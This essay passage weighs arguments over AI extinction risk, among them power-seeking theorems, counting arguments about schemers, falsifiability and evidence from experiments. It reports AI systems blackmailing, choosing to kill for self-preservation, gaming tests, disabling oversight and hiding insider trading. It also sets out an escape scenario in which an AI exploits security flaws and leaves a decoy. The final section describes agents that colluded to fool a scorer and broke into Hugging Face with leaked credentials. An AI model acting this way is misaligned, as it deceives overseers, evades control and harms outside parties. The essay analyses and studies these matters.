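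He also proposes an odd remedy, which he calls Dreamland. Designers replace the shutdown state with a large network of states that the agent can move around freely but never leave. It can only do something harmless there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. In the four-state world, replacing Off with four connected dream states, each with its own random reward, would make entering Dreamland optimal with probability 4/7.

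A defender who accepts this result has to admit that the danger has an easy fix. The defender could instead argue that a sophisticated agent would notice that the dream states are all similar and value them alike. But then the number of states would no longer matter, and the agent might see rooms A, B and C as similar too, which would make the odds even.

Dreamland is a problem even if nobody builds it, because it shows that the figure of 3/4 depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. A defender can reply that the rooms stand for outcomes that differ in ways that matter for many goals, such as whether a factory gets built. This seems plausible, but it is a claim about which goals systems will have, so counting states cannot support it.

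Thorstad's last objection is that we learn little about how an agent will behave by rearranging its values. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would greatly increase the number of rearrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime. Neither his upbringing nor an AI's training selects values at random from the possible rearrangements, so a result that holds for most rearrangements need not hold for most systems.

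Thorstad is less convincing when he argues that a superintelligent system would probably have acceptable values. He thinks that even an imperfectly trained system could reliably conclude that removing itself would be better than disempowering humanity. But a system might understand exactly what people value without sharing those values. He also reports asking GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise a monstrous plan when someone described it, but it is weak evidence about what a far more capable system would do when acting on its own.

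### Counting schemers

Carlsmith used similar reasoning in a later report, *Scheming AIs*. He defines a schemer as a system that behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because pretending to be well behaved would serve any of them, whereas a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to score well in training. The possible systems that score well therefore include more schemers than non-schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, which he calls "hazy", in which the possibility of a schemer deserves substantial weight because training could produce one in many ways, unless there is some reason to think it won't.

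Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would imply that machine learning is impossible. A network overfits if it does well on its training examples but fails on new ones. There are far more ways to overfit than to generalise, since an overfitting network can do almost anything on new examples. Their test case is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 ways to assign an answer to every pair. If the network trains on 992 of the pairs, 19,999^99,999,008 of these assignments get all 992 right, and almost none of those does well on the rest.

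Training clearly does not pick at random from everything that fits the data. Networks generalise even though they can also represent bad solutions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that got nearly all of their training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones. These networks were usually close to the ones that ordinary training finds. Larger networks can express even more bad solutions, but they usually generalise better.

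Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox. In this puzzle, an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and the task is to find the probability that a random chord of the circle is longer than a side of the triangle. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random inside the circle. "A random chord" has no definite meaning until someone says how to pick it, and the same is true of "a random goal".

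Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher, agrees that counting functions is a mistake but says his own arguments count settings of the network's weights. Many more settings produce simple functions than complicated ones, so this count correctly predicts that networks generalise. Turner objects that nobody understands the space of possible weights well enough to count the settings that produce a schemer.

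Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, adds that learning goals may differ from learning addition. Wrong answers to addition problems lower a network's score, but a sufficiently capable scheming AI would score well whatever its goal was, so training could not select good goals over bad ones. He concedes that this takes far more cunning than the game-playing systems in existing experiments have. In one experiment, an agent that was supposed to collect a coin learned to run to the right instead, because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the problem.

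Carlsmith defends the hazy version with an analogy. If all anyone knows about Bob is that he ate out on Saturday in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, it seems reasonable to give substantial probability to Chinese food. Suppose Bob also went golfing last week, although the city has many more cinemas than golf courses. Counting would have given the wrong answer about his leisure, but that is little evidence about what he eats. Similarly, the fact that training avoids overfitting is evidence against schemers only if schemers lack whatever training favours. If training favours simplicity, schemers might even have an advantage, because their goals can be simpler. Carlsmith admits that his argument isn't rigorous and says that direct evidence about what training favours could quickly outweigh it.

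Belrose and Pope are right that a large number of possible schemers does not make a schemer likely. However, they also put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, and refuting an argument for schemers cannot justify a figure that low. They would need evidence that training works against schemers, but they offer only brief suggestions, such as that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change.

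One commenter on the LessWrong post argues that almost any way of spreading probability over goals leaves friendly ones rare, unless someone builds in very specific information. But training is meant to build in specific information. The post's author compares this to evolution: almost none of the DNA sequences that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produced plenty of intelligent animals with legs. Nobody yet knows how hard it is to make training as reliable at producing AI that won't kill us as evolution is at producing legs.

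### Extinction-level Goodhart's Law

None of these models includes people who could die. In *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson ask what a model would need before it could test an argument whose conclusion is human extinction. Their hypothesis, Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, is that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an agent pursued it far enough. It is named after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They discuss a weak version that is only about the limit of extreme optimisation, so someone could accept it and still think that no real system will ever get near that limit. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true.

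They explain their method with an example. Alice has pointed her rocket straight at the Moon and expects it to land there. Bob says it will miss because the Moon will move away before the rocket arrives. A model for checking Bob's argument can be inaccurate in many ways, but it has to include the rocket's direction, the flight time and a moving Moon. If the Moon in the model stood still, the rocket would land, but that result wouldn't refute Bob's argument.

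Their argument for the law has four steps:

1. People's attempts to specify their values will be imperfect, because it is hard to define ideas like "happiness" or "being alive" in terms of physics.
2. A flawed goal gives an agent reasons to disrupt its environment, because it can use almost anything as a resource.
3. Extreme disruption kills everyone, since humans depend on the environment. They would also object to the disruption, which gives the agent a reason to remove them first.
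4. Restrictions will by default fail against a sufficiently powerful agent.

The example for the last step is a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade a person to act for it, copy itself onto a nearby computer, rub out the chalk, or manipulate people in some way nobody had foreseen.

Each step yields a condition that an informative model must meet, and Kovarik and colleagues add two general ones about accuracy and solvability. The four-state world fails every condition except solvability:

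| Condition | What it requires | The four-state world |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The modeller must at least have tried to represent the real phenomenon | Fails: its purpose is to keep the arithmetic easy |
| Human concepts | Things people care about, such as harm, cannot be basic labels | Fails: every state is just a label |
| Dismantling | The agent can change or take apart virtually anything | Fails: the corridor and rooms are fixed |
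| Extinction | Some outcome represents the death of humanity | Fails: it contains no people |
| Ways round restrictions | At least one of: other agents or processes that react flexibly, an agent that can copy itself, restrictions that exist inside the environment, or dynamics unknown to the designer | Fails: it has none of them |
| Solvability | Experts can find near-optimal strategies for the goals in question and prove that they are near-optimal | Passes |

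Relabelling room C "everyone dies" would give the model an extinction outcome, but only as a basic label, which the condition on human concepts rules out. Kovarik and colleagues give the example of a model in which the agent has two actions called "help" and "harm". Such a model couldn't be used to test whether values are hard to specify, because the modeller has already specified them.

The real world meets every condition except solvability, because nobody can work out the best strategy for an agent acting in it. Each of the other conditions seems to make a model more complicated, and none of the further examples that Kovarik and colleagues discuss meets all of them and is also solvable. They suggest that a model meeting all the conditions may be too complex to analyse rigorously. The alternative is to experiment with increasingly powerful AI, which could itself be dangerous. They conclude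 that extinction from AI, whether or not the risk is real, might be "invisible" to existing scientific methods. They have not proved that no suitable model exists.

The solvability condition may also be stricter than necessary. Turner and colleagues proved a result about optimal policies without computing them, because the swap works even for reward functions that nobody has solved. A similar shortcut might work in a richer model, but it would be harder to find. Their theorem requires one set of outcomes to contain an exact copy of another, and they acknowledge that irregular environments often won't satisfy this.

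Kovarik and colleagues also allow that the question could be split into parts, each studied with a simpler model. The four-state world can test one small part of the argument, the claim that a patient agent with no particular goal will usually prefer to keep its options open. Another model might test whether a restriction can hold when the agent can tamper with it. The results can be combined only if they are about the same kind of agent. A theorem about agents with random goals, combined with one about how such agents escape restrictions, would prove nothing about a system whose goals came from training.

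## Whether the claim can be tested

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would be a reason to reject it. Critics often say that the extinction claim is not falsifiable. If they are right, collecting more evidence is pointless, because believers could reconcile their view with any result.

### The demand for a testable hypothesis

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made this charge in a 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman podcast. In *Why They Disagree* (2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to break his reasoning into premises, along with that of guests in hundreds of other episodes. The models worked from summaries, so the wording of the premises is not Andreessen's own. Two doctoral students checked 200 of these chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation.

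On this reading, Andreessen holds that arguments for existential risk contain no testable hypothesis or predictive model, and are religious speculation rather than science. He adds that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. He also sees a contradiction in imagining an AI that is capable enough to destroy the world but so limited that a bug or blind rule-following makes it go wrong.

Carlsmith's version doesn't contain this contradiction, because a system can understand what its designers wanted without sharing their aims. The complaint is also hard to reconcile with the charge that the claim is untestable, since we can reject a contradiction without an experiment. Asking for extraordinary proof likewise assumes that evidence could bear on the claim. The remaining objection is that there is nothing to test.

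Koçak and colleagues compare his reasoning with that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and appeared on the same podcast. In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI system finds security flaws in the computers it runs on and uses them instead of asking people for help, because asking is slow and might alert someone. It leaves a decoy behind, moves to a computing cluster that nobody watches closely, and improves itself there until it can kill everyone. A laboratory can check whether a system finds such flaws and whether it conceals having used them, but no laboratory can safely check whether it would improve itself until it could kill everyone.

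The study's wider results give some hope that evidence will help. Across 7,477 pairs of opposed arguments about existential risk, about 40% of the underlying disagreements concerned causes, about 26% forecasts, 19% current facts and 11% values. Research can narrow disputes about causes, and many forecasts eventually prove right or wrong. However, the arguments came from guests on one podcast, who may not represent the whole debate, and language models classified the disagreements.

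Heidy Khlaaf's demand for falsifiability goes further than Popper's. She wants falsifiability so that science doesn't resemble religious argument, and says "you need to be able to prove or disprove" scientific claims, according to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Popper thought observations could refute a theory but never prove it. He also required only that a refuting observation be possible, whereas Khlaaf seems to want a test that somebody could carry out.

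### Tests that nobody should run

A claim is untestable in principle if no possible observation bears on it. Norton's *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience* (2025) gives the example of universes that exist alongside ours but never affect it. Of the seven premises, only the value judgement in premise 6 comes close to being untestable in this way, and the extinction claim does not need it.

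Many more claims are untestable only for now. For most of the history of atomic theory, its supporters had to say that atoms were too small to detect, but better instruments eventually made it possible to detect them. Similarly, nobody can experiment on AI systems that do not exist yet, but people will find out whether companies build the systems that premise 1 describes.

Premises 5 and 7 have a different problem, because testing them directly would risk the disaster. The obvious test of premise 5 is to give a powerful misaligned system the chance to take over. Kovarik and colleagues point out that nobody should test the extinction hypothesis this way unless they are already confident it is false. The nuclear winter hypothesis has the same problem, since a direct test would require a nuclear war.

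Claims like these are still falsifiable in Popper's sense. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the title of the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, would be false if a superintelligence existed and people were still alive. A prediction that AI will have killed everyone by 2030 is false if anyone is alive in 2031. But Coxon and Hubinger spoke of what could happen, and survival would be only weak evidence against a 10% chance of death.

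The book's title gives no deadline, which is a weakness. If people were still alive a year after someone built a superintelligence, a defender could say that it was waiting to act. Norton describes similar reasoning in cosmology. Cosmologists assume that the universe looks roughly the same everywhere on a large enough scale. Whenever they find irregularities at one scale, they can appeal to a larger one, so if space is infinite, nothing could refute the assumption. A defender of the extinction claim can likewise respond to each well-behaved AI system by pointing to a more capable one that does not exist yet.

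### *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), a reply to that book, makes the charge most fully. In it, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of offering parables in place of evidence. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, and they begin by saying that critics expect their work to destroy the world. They would lose business if governments accepted the book's conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares have commitments too, since their institute has spent years promoting that conclusion, but we can't tell which side is right from what each has at stake.

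The book's thesis is that if companies go on training AI systems by anything like today's methods, the systems will have preferences very different from ours and, once they are more powerful than humans, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that has evidence behind it and makes testable predictions about earlier systems. They admit it would be unreasonable to ask to see an unfriendly superintelligence, but they call a theory about deep learning that applies only to future superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable".

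This is a fair standard for a thesis about existing training methods, because researchers can study what those methods produce. But Barnett and colleagues find practically no empirical research in the book's main chapter on misalignment, which has about 800 words on a conversation between two aliens and more than 1,400 on an imaginary AI company.

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer six pieces of evidence in an online appendix:

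- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed, schemed, wrote computer worms and left messages for itself.
- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT began to flatter its users excessively after an update.
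- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that cases such as a chatbot imitating Hitler are what one would expect if AI systems had "alien drives", and not if it were easy to make AI nice. Barnett and colleagues reply that every item on the list is human behaviour. Hitler was a real person and an antisemite, so they don't consider a chatbot that imitates him alien. They add that such behaviour is rare in both chatbots and people. They also argue that since Yudkowsky and Soares favour making humans more intelligent, the two should accept superintelligent AI whose morals resemble those of humans.

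The two sides are comparing different theories. The six cases may well fit human drives better than alien ones, but they are still evidence against the theory that niceness is easy. Resemblance to humans is also not very reassuring, since it can mean resemblance to Hitler. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay by Barnett and colleagues also appeared, calls alien preferences a red herring. A single human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous, because other people would not share all of that person's preferences. So the "human, not alien" reading weakens the book's account of why AI would be dangerous more than it weakens premise 3 (safe versions are much harder to build). But it also suggests a remedy, because developers might remove vices that a model learned from human writing by changing its training data.

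The appendix also mentions that jailbreaks, prompts crafted to get round a model's safeguards, produce strange behaviour. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to think that a superintelligence would operate in an environment where inputs are selected to cause such behaviour. That seems right for ordinary use, though people do deliberately attack AI products.

The essay's main evidence on the other side is everyday experience. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that never came up in training, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that companies train a chatbot until it says it is friendly, so its saying this is little evidence that it is. Many different goals could lead a system to act friendly, and they think most of those goals would end badly if a powerful system pursued them.

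Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say this about anybody. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but people share cookies for many reasons, and a plot is implausible without specific evidence. This is a good answer to anyone who treats friendliness itself as sinister. But the poisoning plot is implausible largely because we know how billions of other people have behaved, including when nobody could stop them. We have no such record for AI systems with the power to take over.

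The essay is inconsistent about whether the theory can be tested. It claims that everyday good behaviour by AI systems is evidence against the theory, which means that observations do bear on it. Its better complaint is about the theory's defenders. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated neither language models nor how easy it would be to make such capable systems behave well, and then said that their theory had been compatible with these developments all along. Norton regards this kind of evasion as a warning sign. For example, when dowsing, the practice of finding underground water with a stick, proved incompatible with physics, one of its defenders proposed that dowsers were clairvoyant. But the essay quotes none of the earlier predictions, so it does not establish that Yudkowsky and Soares have done the same.

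### Evolution and gradient descent

The book argues for alien preferences mainly by analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured animals that left more descendants, but nobody could easily have predicted from this that humans would enjoy ice cream or that peacocks would grow enormous tails. Developers train AI by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network so that its outputs score better. Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers similarly cannot predict what a system will want from what they train it to do.

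Barnett and colleagues accept that natural selection and gradient descent both make repeated adjustments towards some objective, but they find little else in common. Natural selection can change only the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and nothing the animal learns during its life, so it influences motives only coarsely. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a network, and these directly determine how it behaves. Evolution is more like training one program that then trains another. The second program's quirks would be hard to predict, but we can infer little from that about a network that developers train directly.

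They prefer to compare gradient descent with learning in the human brain. Someone raised in a culture where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral will very probably think so too. By this analogy, training an AI does produce what its developers train for.

The objection greatly weakens the argument from evolution, but developers who control every parameter still don't control what their training examples leave open. Direct training taught the coin-collecting agent to run to the right, on levels where doing so always led to the coin. The example also supports the essay's case, because moving the coin during training was a simple fix. Whether developers can always find an equivalent fix is an open question. Upbringing is an imperfect guide too, since many people raised to condemn sex before marriage have it anyway.

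Another commenter on the forum uses the evolution analogy differently, to argue that a mismatch between what training rewards and what a system wants might stay hidden until the system gains new options. Once humans became very capable, they stopped having as many children as they could, because the desires evolution gave them no longer led to that result. Barnett and colleagues explain why gradient descent should produce smaller mismatches than evolution did, but not why any that remain should show up early.

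### One try or many

Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity will get one try at aligning a superintelligence. In their view, AI is at first too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, but past a certain point it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only before that point, but they need the ideas to work after it.

Barnett and colleagues ask why we should expect such a sharp boundary. Cars, planes and electricity became much safer because people used successive versions and fixed the faults they found. An agent's power can fall anywhere between none and enough to take over the world easily. Microsoft is somewhere in the middle, since nobody could easily shut it down but it could not wipe out humanity. If scientists made people slightly more intelligent in each generation, the enhanced people could eventually defeat everyone else, but there would be many chances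 to notice problems first.

The book uses another parable to argue that slow progress would not make AI safe. If people tried to enslave unfriendly dragons, the grown dragons would roast them no matter how slowly they had grown. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether slower growth would make them safer. They say we do know that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, watched for problems and patched them.

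Yann LeCun holds a similar view. As Koçak and colleagues reconstruct it, he expects developers to start with systems as smart as a cat and add guardrails as they build smarter ones, much as engineers refined jet engines over decades without a general theory of safety. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require extremely complex software to have no bugs for a hundred years or more. That standard is much stricter than Carlsmith's, which covers only the inputs a system actually receives.

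Gradual progress makes the gap easier to cross but doesn't remove it, because some system will still be the first that could win. If that system closely resembles the one before it, engineers will have good reason to trust their tests. The worry is that a system with a long-term plan might act very differently from a nearly identical predecessor because it has a better chance of winning. Barnett and colleagues reasonably answer that systems in their middle range, which can resist control in some circumstances, should sometimes do so, and people would notice.

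In the summer of 2026, after the essay appeared, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated, as writing that the attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. But Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* found little evidence that the agents had acted of their own volition.

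### Whether falsifiability matters

Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, thinks falsifiability is the wrong test of good science because bad theories pass it too easily. Nineteenth-century advocates of a flat Earth had an absurd theory, but it was falsifiable. They drew a disc with the North Pole at its centre, which implied that the southern tips of Africa and South America were much further apart than sailors found them to be. Dowsing is also falsifiable, and in 1986 a German government ministry paid for a test of 500 dowsers.

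Some sensible proposals fail the test. Chemists once could not rule out an undiscovered element between nitrogen and oxygen by searching, because they would have had to search everywhere, forever. Physics later gave them good reason to think that no such element exists. Norton distinguishes strong proposals from weak ones by how much the evidence supports them, which is a matter of degree.

Norton's argument counts against Khlaaf's rule but does little to help defenders of the extinction claim. To meet his standard, they have to say what evidence they have, and naming an observation that would refute the claim is not enough. They have very little evidence for premise 7.

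A claim can be true even if nobody can test it. In roughly 100 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have carried all distant galaxies out of sight. Astronomers living then could not observe them, but the hypothesis that they exist would still be correct. Suspicion of untestable claims is a sensible rule of thumb, because people who want to protect a belief often make it impossible to refute. The extinction claim, however, would be hard to test even if all its defenders were honest, because extinction would kill the observers.

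A claim can be falsifiable even when its negation is not. Norton illustrates this point, made by the philosopher Carl Hempel, with the claim that all electrons have a spin of one half. A single exception would refute it, but nobody can refute the claim that at least one electron has a different spin, because that would require checking every electron. Some defenders of the extinction claim therefore make a logical error when they treat falsifiability as symmetric. They argue that if nobody can falsify the claim that AI will kill everyone, then nobody can falsify the claim that it won't, so the charge of unfalsifiability counts equally against both sides.

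Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" is more testable than its denial. One superintelligence that left people alive for good would refute it, but no disaster could refute the claim that somebody could build one safely, because a different design might have worked. Most critics, however, make the stronger claim that companies will keep AI under control by fixing problems as they appear, which a permanent loss of control would refute.

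Soares's view that the details hardly matter also relies on the idea that endpoints can be easier to predict than paths. A beginner who plays chess against a strong program can be sure of losing without foreseeing any of its moves. Barnett and colleagues would accept such a prediction only if it followed from a theory with evidence behind it. The chess prediction meets this condition, because strong programs have beaten weak players many times and everyone knows that the program is trying to win. There is no comparable record for superintelligent systems, and what they would be trying to do is itself in dispute, so a forecast about them can leave out the path only if it has other support.

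### What good behaviour is worth

A claim and its negation can differ in whether they can be falsified, but an observation that makes one more probable makes the other less probable by the same amount. A worked example with invented numbers illustrates how much a record of good behaviour should reassure us.

The claim is that if developers go on using today's methods, their systems will seek power in unintended ways once they are capable enough. Suppose its prior, meaning its probability before the new evidence, is 10%. Then a year passes in which nobody catches an AI system plotting. If the claim is true, the chance of such a quiet year is 0.9, because today's systems may be too weak to gain anything by plotting. If it is false, the chance is 0.99. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability:

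(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 0.092

The quiet year lowers the probability from 10% to about 9.2%. In a separate experiment, with the probability again starting at 10%, a system can switch off its monitoring while apparently unobserved. Suppose it does so with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false, since confusing instructions could also cause this.

| Observation | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Probability afterwards |
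|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet year | 0.9 | 0.99 | 9.2% |
| Someone catches a system plotting during the year | 0.1 | 0.01 | 53% |
| System switches off its monitoring | 0.6 | 0.3 | 18% |
| System leaves its monitoring on | 0.4 | 0.7 | 6% |

If Yudkowsky and Soares would count plotting as evidence for their view, they must count good behaviour in ordinary use as some evidence against it, though they can consistently treat that evidence as weak. Good behaviour in the experiment lowers the probability much further than the quiet year does, so in that respect the experiment is the better test.

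Barnett and colleagues would dispute the figure of 0.9. They think the book's theory most naturally predicts that we would catch AI systems plotting. If that theory gave a quiet year only a 0.5 chance, one such year would cut the probability to 5.3%. At 0.9, ten quiet years would lower it to about 4% if the years were independent. Conversations with the same chatbot are not independent tests, because a system that was pretending in one would probably be pretending in all.

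In these terms, a theory is untestable if every observation is as likely on that theory as on its rivals. The problem is usually that people decide how likely the theory made a result only after seeing it. A believer might say after a quiet year that the theory had always predicted one. Sceptics can do the same, and a commenter on the forum complains that whenever researchers get an AI to behave badly in an experiment, people dismiss the result as artificial.

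Sceptics' forecasts can fail too. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that Pinker, a psychologist, has seemed to find further gains in AI's intelligence implausible at every stage since GPT-2 in 2019. If Alexander describes Pinker's view correctly, AI has repeatedly made gains that Pinker found implausible.

### Predictions to make in advance

Scripps News contrasts the extinction claim with Elon Musk's aim of putting people on Mars in five to seven years. People can already assess Musk's claim by checking whether his company has a working vehicle or a lander. Defenders and critics of the extinction argument could likewise commit to intermediate signs for judging it.

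Some candidate predictions come from Koçak and colleagues' comparison of LeCun and Yampolskiy, which reduces their disagreement to three questions: whether capability will increase gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could make the failures of rogue ones recoverable, and whether the history of technological countermeasures applies to risks that allow no second chance. Others follow from the conflicting arguments in the book and the essay. Neither side has formally adopted the predictions below, but they fit what each has argued.

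| What to measure | Pessimists should expect | Optimists should expect |
|---|---|---|
| Whether safety fixes developed on weaker systems work on stronger ones | They often fail as capability rises | They mostly carry over, with some adjustment |
| Behaviour when a system has good reason to think nobody can catch it | It gets worse, especially in systems that plan well | It stays much the same |
| The kind of misbehaviour that remains after training | More of it has no human counterpart | It consists of familiar human vices and becomes rarer |
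| The size of the jump in capability between versions | Some jumps are too large for old safety tests to remain useful | Steps are small enough for developers to find and fix problems |
| Whether AI systems that monitor other systems stop serious attacks | The monitors miss them or join in | The monitors usually stop them |

Counting incidents would not show which side is right, because a fall in reported misbehaviour could mean either that developers are fixing the problem or that systems are getting better at hiding it. Comparing how a system behaves when watched and unwatched is more informative, but only if researchers can make the system believe that it is unwatched. A capable system that recognises the test could behave well just because it is being watched.

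The forecasts also need numbers and dates, because a claim like "alignment will get harder" is nearly impossible to refute. A pessimist could instead predict that a training method which cuts unauthorised actions by 50% in one generation of models will cut them by less than 25% two generations later, on the same test. An optimist could predict that the method will keep working, and either could turn out to be wrong. Either result would bear mainly on premise 3. It would not show whether people could recover from a serious loss of control or survive a permanent one.

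## What existing AI systems show

Most of the evidence from existing AI systems bears on premise 1 (highly capable systems that plan and understand power become possible), premise 3 (safe versions are much harder to build) and premise 4 (some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and with high impact). It comes from experiments, from accidents in the summer of 2026 and from estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research. People use it to support three conclusions: that AI systems sometimes misbehave, that they misbehave because they have stable goals, and that far more capable systems would still do so. A single well-documented incident can establish the first conclusion, but it is much weaker evidence for the second and weaker still for the third, which concerns systems that nobody has built.

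### The evidence in 2023

In 2023, the case that AI systems would seek power rested almost entirely on theory. For *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) read the literature on specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation and power-seeking, compiled a database of examples and interviewed six researchers who work on existential risk from AI. She acknowledges that she interviewed no sceptics.

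She found strong evidence for specification gaming, in which a system does what its designers literally asked for but not what they wanted. OpenAI once trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent scored highest by going round in circles, repeatedly crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race. Most of the clear cases come from toy environments like this one, but some deployed systems have done real harm. In 2019, a healthcare system used the predicted cost of patients' care to judge how sick they were. It rated Black patients as less sick than white patients, even when the Black patients had more chronic illnesses, because unequal access to care meant that less money was spent on them.

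The evidence was weaker for goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it later. For example, the agent that should have collected a coin learned to run to the right instead. Hadshar found such cases only in demonstrations, and none had caused real harm. Researchers could observe only what the systems did, so they couldn't tell whether a system had learned a goal or just a habit that happened to work. She also points out that a system that has learned the wrong thing often performs badly. One network learned to treat tumours as malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph. It would fail on more varied pictures, so nobody is likely to deploy it.

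Hadshar thought the theoretical evidence for the thesis that AI systems would seek power was strong, but the observational evidence was weak. She counted theorems about optimal policies in its favour, although they depend on assumptions about goals that training may not satisfy. Language models had expressed a willingness to acquire resources or avoid shutdown, but they might only have been imitating their training text. She knew of no convincing case of an AI system seeking power in the real world. She suggested that the systems of the time might not have pursued goals persistently enough, or that the thesis might be wrong, and that nobody could tell which by observing those systems. She concluded that it was hard to be very confident either that the risk was large or that there was none.

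### Chimpanzees and schemers

Researchers have since tested whether language models would scheme, that is, pursue misaligned goals covertly and strategically, usually by putting the model in a fictional situation. In one experiment, a model managed a stock portfolio, read an email from a worried manager and received an insider tip. It sometimes traded on the tip and then hid the reason from the manager. The blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 that Yudkowsky and Soares cite happened in a similar fictional situation, in which the model learned from an email that an employee was having an affair.

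*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, compares this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The best-known example is Washoe, a chimpanzee whom Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised like a child and taught 132 signs. When Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". This looked like a new compound word, but she may simply have signed about the water and then about the bird.

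The excitement ended when the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly been prompting Nim's signs. Nim's most famous "sentence" was 16 signs long and repeatedly demanded an orange. His signing could be explained without language if he produced signs more or less at random until someone gave him what he wanted.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in research on scheming: too many anecdotes, too few control conditions, no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and descriptions that imply the models have minds. They want better experiments because they think the risk might be real.

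Their criticism is strongest where the researchers more or less asked for the bad behaviour. In one experiment, researchers gave models a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and told them to achieve it at all costs because nothing else mattered. After finding out that their developers wanted something else, the models sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism when they had the opportunity, but in doing so they were following their instructions rather literally. The blackmail scenario has a different weakness. It contains a secret and a reason to exploit it, so a model trained on thousands of novels may just be continuing the plot.

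Summerfield and colleagues distinguish capability, what a system can do, from propensity, what it tends to do. The staged experiments are good evidence of capability, since a model that writes a competent blackmail letter in a fictional scenario could presumably write one in earnest. They are poor evidence of propensity, in this case whether the model would write such a letter without a script.

### The attack on Hugging Face

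In July 2026, about 700 AI agents run by OpenAI made an unscripted attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were among tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched in ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a code that proves it got in. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. Three outside researchers, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI finding out why the attack happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their account.

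ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its tasks are unintentionally impossible because the program cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another on an internal OpenAI system. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the codes without breaking into anything, and they could have submitted these for full marks. But they had read the paper that describes the test and wrongly concluded from it that OpenAI was using an automated scorer to search their records for cheating, so they spent days trying to fool that scorer.

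The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. One agent found working login credentials on the internet, and others aimed to use the company's private data to find out how the scorer worked. METR concludes that this motive mattered more than stealing the answers. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. Their written reasoning, the text a model produces as it works towards an action, described the attack as unethical and outside their task. They gained access to several private database records and repositories before Hugging Face shut them out.

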